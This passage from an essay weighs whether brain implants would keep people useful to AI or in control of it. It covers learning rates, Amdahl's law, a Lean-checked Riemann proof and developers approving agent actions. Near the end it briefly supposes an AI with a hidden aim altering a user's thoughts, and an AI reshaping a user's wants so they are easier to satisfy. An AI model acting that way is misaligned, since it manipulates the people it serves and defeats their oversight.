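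Jiang does think implants could speed up practice by giving richer feedback, correcting errors sooner and guiding the brain's changes. This would be valuable, but it is a much more modest claim than uploading.

Jiang explicitly leaves open whether a device could write facts and abstract ideas into the brain. Facts depend on what the person already knows, though not on the shape of their hands. "Penguins can't fly" is useful only to someone with a concept of penguins, and people's concepts differ. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who mostly assumed that everyone shared their own. A device would have to attach the new fact to each recipient's own concept.

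Other findings they review make this look less hopeless. When people who speak English, Chinese or French hear the same story, their brain activity fits a common conceptual space, so a computer could perhaps learn to translate between one brain's concepts and another's. But reading out a rough translation is much easier than writing one in, because writing means changing the right connections without disturbing the memories that already use them.

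### What would count as faster learning

A test of uploading should use material that nobody can guess, such as the order of a shuffled deck of cards, because someone who recalls a predictable text may have learned very few bits. The implant would deliver the order with nothing to see or hear, and the person would have to recall it five minutes later, as in speed cards. Someone who succeeded after one second of stimulation would have learned 226 bits in that second, about 13 times the record rate. Researchers would need to compare the result with the same person's rate when looking at the cards, and to count the hours spent learning to use the implant as well as those spent practicing with cards. If the person had to interpret the stimulation as a code and then memorize the cards in the usual way, the implant would have added a new sense without making learning any faster.

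Recalling a list is also weak evidence of knowledge. A harder test would be to teach someone 1,000 invented words with randomly assigned meanings. Matching every word to its meaning takes about 8,500 bits of information, so someone who learned them all in a minute would be taking in about 142 bits per second. To show that this was more than rote recall, the person would have to come back the next day and understand new sentences made from the words.

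For skills, the useful measure is hours of practice. If people who received stimulation learned to juggle in five hours, and others with the same implant switched off needed ten, the device would have doubled the speed of learning. A claim that the device had uploaded the skill would require someone who had never juggled to do it on the first try.

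## A person directing AI systems: what a faster link would change

The last premise of Musk's argument is that a faster link would keep people useful to AI systems, or in control of them. Whether it would depends largely on how people spend their time when directing AI. A faster link can shorten only the time they spend getting words out or taking them in, not the time they spend thinking or waiting for the AI to finish.

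Computer engineers face the same problem when they speed up one part of a machine, and they estimate the benefit with a formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time spent communicating, and s is the factor by which the link speeds up that part. Suppose communicating takes 6 minutes of an hour's work, so p is 0.1. If the link is ten times faster, s is 10, the 6 minutes fall to 36 seconds, and the whole job takes 54.6 minutes. A link that took no time at all would cut the job to 54 minutes, so the most any link can save is 10%.

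The table gives the speedup for other values of p.

| Share of time spent communicating | Link twice as fast | Link ten times as fast | Perfect link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

Paralyzed people are often near the bottom of the table. If a 200-word email needs five minutes of thought, writing it at eight words per minute, about the speed of the best cursor implant in 2017, takes another 25 minutes. At the 56 words per minute of Harrell's speech implant, writing it takes less than four minutes, so the whole job goes three and a half times as fast. A healthy person typing 60 words per minute needs just over eight minutes in total, and even a perfect link would make them only 1.7 times as fast. The gain would be even smaller if they did some of their thinking while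 they typed.

Software developers who use coding agents (AI programs that write and run code with little help) give some idea of p for healthy people. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions and found that the agent's running time, excluding time spent waiting for the user, closely tracked the length of the session. Users therefore seem to have kept their agents waiting for only a small part of the session, though the figures leave out anything users did before and after it. In a survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 people explained what had slowed them down when they used such agents. Wrong or poor output came up in 49% of the answers, prompting and steering in 21%, and checking in 18%. A faster link could help with only part of the prompting and steering.

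Musk could reply that p will grow as AI gets faster. Suppose the hour consists of 6 minutes of communicating, 6 of thinking and 48 of waiting for the AI. If the AI becomes 50 times faster, the wait shrinks to about a minute and the job takes 13 minutes, nearly half of which is communicating. Much the same happens if the person fills the waiting time by directing other agents. A perfect link would then nearly double the person's speed. This is probably the best case for the link, but it can't do more than that because the six minutes of thinking remain. If people can't form choices much faster than they can say them, some of the communicating time is also thinking time, and the gain is smaller.

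Users also often haven't fully decided what they want when they make a request. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions, in which Tang and colleagues found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. A faster link could let developers send each message more quickly, but they would still need to see what the agent had produced before they knew what to ask for next.

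### How much a slow person can direct

A person doesn't have to match an AI's output to direct it, because one instruction can start a lot of work. Ten bits per second for an hour comes to 36,000 bits, enough to pick one option out of 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 10,000 digits. If the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe were numbered, a typist working at that rate could specify any one of them in under half a minute.

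*Codified Context* (2026) describes a software project in which 2,801 human prompts led to 16,522 autonomous agent steps, or about six per prompt. The ratio can be much higher. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt.

The AI makes all the choices that the prompt leaves open. If a request carries 100 bits and the program takes a million bits to describe, the person's words settled at most 100 of them. The rest came from the AI's training, its guesses about what the person wants, or chance. This is harmless when the person doesn't care about the details or when the AI fills them in as the person would have wished. A short instruction therefore gives a person a lot of power only when the AI understands what they want and acts on it.

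Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, proposes a way to measure how much a person gains by directing an agent:

leverage = human work saved ÷ (planning time + interruption time + review time)

Planning is the time the person spends specifying the task, interruptions are the time spent answering the agent's questions while it works, and review is the time spent checking the result. If an agent saves eight hours of work and the person spends 20 minutes on all three, the leverage is 24.

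Loosmore argues that every task requires a certain amount of information from the person, who can choose only when to supply it. If the person leaves something out of the instructions, the agent will have to ask about it or the person will have to correct the result.

Each direction of communication has its own limit. Loosmore puts the limit on human output near 20 bits per second, the rate of speech, and thinks there is much more room to improve input. Suppose a person reviews 9,000 bits of results, reading at 18 bits per second, and sends 1,000 bits of corrections at 10 bits per second. Reading takes 500 seconds and correcting takes 100. An instant link for sending corrections would cut the review from 600 seconds to 500, while doubling the speed at which the person takes in results would cut it to 350.

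Loosmore's example of faster input is a well-designed dashboard, which he says conveys orders of magnitude more bits per second than prose. This may be true of the signal that reaches the eye, but it is doubtful that a person understands information that much faster, since even trained readers and listeners take in less than 60 bits per second of language. A good chart probably helps mainly by reducing the number of bits the reader needs.

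Loosmore expects interruptions and review to shrink toward zero as agents learn about their users and automatic checks take over from people. Planning can't shrink to zero, because each new task contains something that the agent could not have predicted. The highest possible leverage for a task is then

maximum leverage = human work saved × human output rate ÷ unpredictable bits

This formula is more favorable to Musk than Amdahl's, because leverage rises in proportion to the output rate. If a task saves eight hours and takes 3,000 unpredictable bits to describe, a person sending 20 bits per second can describe it in 150 seconds, for a leverage of 192. Doubling the rate to 40 bits per second doubles the leverage to 384, but it saves the person only 75 seconds. To benefit much, they would need another eight-hour task ready to describe in those 75 seconds, and another after that, which means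 forming new intentions at 40 bits per second all day. According to the ceiling argument, people can't do this.

People can also get more done with the same effort, without an implant, by planning once for many tasks. Someone who spends ten minutes setting up a daily report has spent less than two seconds per report after a year, not counting the time it takes to fix the instructions when something changes.

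*Leverage Laws* presents a theory with no measurements of its own, and Loosmore excludes brain implants from its scope. It does propose a test of the idea that the two directions have separate limits. People would do matched tasks either with faster input to the agent, such as dictation, or with a clearer display of its results. If the idea is right, dictation should mainly shorten planning, and the display should mainly shorten review. If both shortened every stage about equally, the idea would be wrong.

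### Checking the work

Human review is less certain to disappear. A person can describe a task in a minute and get back more than they could read in a year.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At two seconds per line, reading it would take 394 days without rest, or more than three years at eight hours a day. Alpöge's ordinary written version was no easier to read, at more than 250,000 pages.

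The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day, though nobody had read all of it. In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer generally checks the steps because there are so many.

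The communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes how they reached their verdict. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem the code proved was exactly the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Several independently written checkers then checked the proof, to guard against a flaw in any one of them. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results also found no errors.

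The computers could not confirm that the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already checked that statement by reading it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows why this matters in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. If a different theorem contained a similar mistake, an AI could produce a valid proof of a statement other than the one intended.

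When the statement is short, a slow reader can judge a very large piece of work by reading a few lines and trusting the checkers with the rest. But some statements are long. Buzzard describes a version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, whose statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. An AI system recently proved a theorem classifying certain algebraic structures, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of those definitions.

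People can also misunderstand what a computer has checked. OpenAI supplied Lean code with 290 of its October results, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed might assume so. Torres describes a similar problem with a result about the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that OpenAI's published Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof, so checking the Lean proof gave no assurance about the written one.

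A checked proof also doesn't give anyone an understanding of why the theorem is true. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof, but thirteen of its steps are still taken on trust. AI systems may help readers most by shortening their own work. Five days after the original release, a version of the proof appeared with only 76,000 lines. At two seconds per line, reading it would take 42 hours, a reduction by a factor of more than 200, which is a greater speedup than any implant is likely to give a reader.

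### Approving work without a proof

Most work has no formal statement to check it against. Tests can catch many errors in a program, but someone still has to judge whether it does what its users need, and no tool like Lean can check a business plan or a speech. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of developers reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only one of six kinds of task on which developers did not, on average, report spending less time.

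Developers also have to decide which actions an agent may take as it works, such as deleting a file or reading a password. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Most said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervision mentally demanding, and 59% found it very demanding to review unfamiliar code. The survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers did not aim for a representative sample, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

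Someone who approves 99 of every 100 of an AI agent's requests conveys only about 0.08 bits per decision, because the answer is almost always yes. Someone who approves everything conveys no information and has no influence on what the agent does. A brain link would save almost no time, since clicking a button takes a fraction of a second. Working out what a command would do takes longer, and a link that made approval effortless might tempt people to skip that step.

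Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. More than half of the answers were requests for agents with limited powers, visible actions, or reversible mistakes. An agent that can change only one backed-up folder needs less supervision than one that can send payments. Such limits help a slow supervisor by leaving fewer decisions that need careful attention.

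### Making sense of what arrives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about brain implants in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that a commenter quotes under *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. The eyes already send the brain a huge amount of data, and the visual cortex specializes in extracting meaning from it. Bostrom argued that sending the brain more data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it.

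That machinery includes almost all of the brain, so an upgrade would amount to a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom considered another name for human-level AI. Anyone who could build one would not need to implant it, since a computer "might as well have a metal casing as one of bone". He also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant more safely and cheaply by using their eyes and hands with a computer outside the body.

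Another commenter replied that output offered the better opportunity, since people manage only a few bits per second in that direction. This is a fair criticism, because Musk complains mostly about slow output, while Bostrom's strongest point is about input. Zheng and Meister's evidence that people form choices slowly is a more direct answer to Musk. But Bostrom's objection applies fully to checking an AI's work. An implant could deliver 17 million lines of Lean to the brain in a minute, and the person would be no closer to knowing whether the proof was right.

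Serruya makes the same point about thinking in general when he remarks that a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink "remains a bonobo". He attributes the difference between a bonobo's abilities and a person's to internal structure, including the person's more elaborate prefrontal cortex, larger cerebellum and circuits for language. He compares a faster link to adding USB ports to a computer, which doesn't change its processor. He thinks real enhancement would require an additional structure, built from the brain's standard circuits, that developed alongside the person's own brain.

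The comparison is convincing about a link on its own, but advocates want to link people to a powerful AI. If someone connected a bonobo to such a system, the pair could prove theorems, but the bonobo's own abilities would not change. It might contribute only a desire, such as wanting fruit.

### If the AI becomes part of the person

The advocates' best reply accepts that the biological brain is slow. If the AI becomes part of the person, they can say, its speed is the person's speed, and the biological part no longer has to keep up. Musk argued in 2016 that people would have no dictator AI to fear because "we are the AI, collectively" (quoted in Muskwiki's *Merging with AI*). His idea that phones already form a third layer of the mind leads to the same conclusion. 快科技 reports that he imagines people and machines as natural extensions of each other, so that machines do not replace people.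 *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces, also presents the interfaces as a way to preserve human agency.

Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* describes what a faster link might feel like, based on a conversation with the writer Ramez Naam. With a simple interface, a person would think of a question and see the answer as text in their mind. With a better one, they would know the answer a second later, as if they had remembered it. Eventually the answer would arrive as soon as they wanted it, and they couldn't tell whether it had come from their own memory or from a computer. At the most advanced level, they could understand a whole novel as though they had read it. Naam thinks this would take a very long time to achieve, if it ever happened.

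The reply has some merit, because people already count fast, unconscious processes as their own. When someone walks to a destination they have chosen, circuits in the cerebellum and spinal cord control the muscles, but we still say that the person is walking. If ten bits per second is enough to direct a body that makes hundreds of small corrections, perhaps it is enough to direct an AI as well.

But the cerebellum is much safer to rely on than an AI. It has no plans of its own, its work covers a narrow range of tasks, and its failures are usually obvious because the person stumbles. An AI that handled someone's correspondence, money and research would make choices the person might care about but never notice. A company would probably have trained it and might be able to change it overnight. A connection inside the skull would not make the AI share its user's goals.

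A close connection could even make mistakes harder to catch. People can doubt a website because they know they are reading one. If an AI's answer felt like a memory, they would not know it came from the AI. Wait But Why acknowledges that a hacker might use an interface to change someone's thoughts or vote without their knowledge. An AI with a mistaken belief or a hidden aim could do the same.

Musk's suggestion that humans would supply the "will" also has a problem. The same article describes future interfaces that would adjust people's wants, for example by turning down a craving for sugar. That might be welcome when the person chooses it. But if an AI had the job of satisfying a person's wants and could also alter them, it could succeed by making the person want whatever was easiest to provide. The person's wants would then no longer be an independent check on the AI.

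### Competing and being in control

Even if none of this went wrong, the merged system could be highly competitive while the human part contributed only an occasional goal. If the system produces a million bits per second and the person contributes ten, the person's share is one part in 100,000. The person could still be in control, just as an owner who gives a company one instruction a year can still be in charge of it, provided the managers follow the instruction and the owner can find out when they don't and replace them. These conditions depend little on how fast the owner can talk.

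The behavioral rate counts the bits by which a person's choices determine the outcome, which suggests a test for whether someone has any control over a merged system. They have some control, however few bits they send, if the system would have acted differently had they wanted something different. If it would have done the same thing whatever they wanted, they are contributing nothing, even if the system is extremely successful and they feel that every decision was theirs.

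Competition may also push people out of merged systems. In the earlier example, a person with a perfect link to an AI 50 times faster than today's would finish the job in seven minutes, including six minutes of the person's thinking. A rival AI that didn't wait for a human could finish in one minute. Waiting for the person might be worthwhile if their judgment improved the result, but otherwise the merged system would be faster without their input.

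Something like this has happened in chess. When *Superintelligence* came out, one commenter could still point to teams of a competent player and a laptop that beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Another commenter guessed that a brain link would help such a team somewhat in very fast games but very little in ordinary ones, which is what Amdahl's law predicts. But a faster link would not help a team whose best strategy is to play whatever move the program suggests.

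Zheng and Meister expect machines to take over activities where speed matters. Today's roads suit drivers who process about ten bits per second. Once the last human driver retires, they write, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that think at kilobits per second, and people should keep off them, just as snails should keep off highways. People would still have a place in the world under this forecast, without becoming competitive with machines.

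Musk has also given a reason for merging with AI that concerns power more than speed. He told Axios that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it. But whether a merger would achieve this depends on who owns the AI systems and who can change them. Someone with a megabit implant and a rented AI could lose access if the company closed their account, a risk they would not face with a keyboard and an AI of their own.

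### The merger that survives

A loose version of merger survives these objections. People supply goals, limits and occasional corrections at their ordinary speed, AI systems do the fast work, and other programs check as much of it as they can. This is close to Altman's broad use of the word "merger", which includes friendship with a chatbot, and to what Alpöge did when he guided Claude through months of work on the Riemann hypothesis. An implant can make a large difference to someone who can't speak or use their hands. For most other people it would be a convenience, with larger gains in work where they already know what they want and the AI can't continue until they say it.

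This kind of merger can leave people in control, provided that the AI does what they mean and they can tell when it doesn't. But it can't make them as fast as an AI that acts without consulting anyone. Where speed decides who wins, people would need rules that slow the AIs down. Zheng and Meister report that StarCraft tournament organizers already have such a rule, which lets AI players compete against humans only at a rate of actions that a person can sustain.
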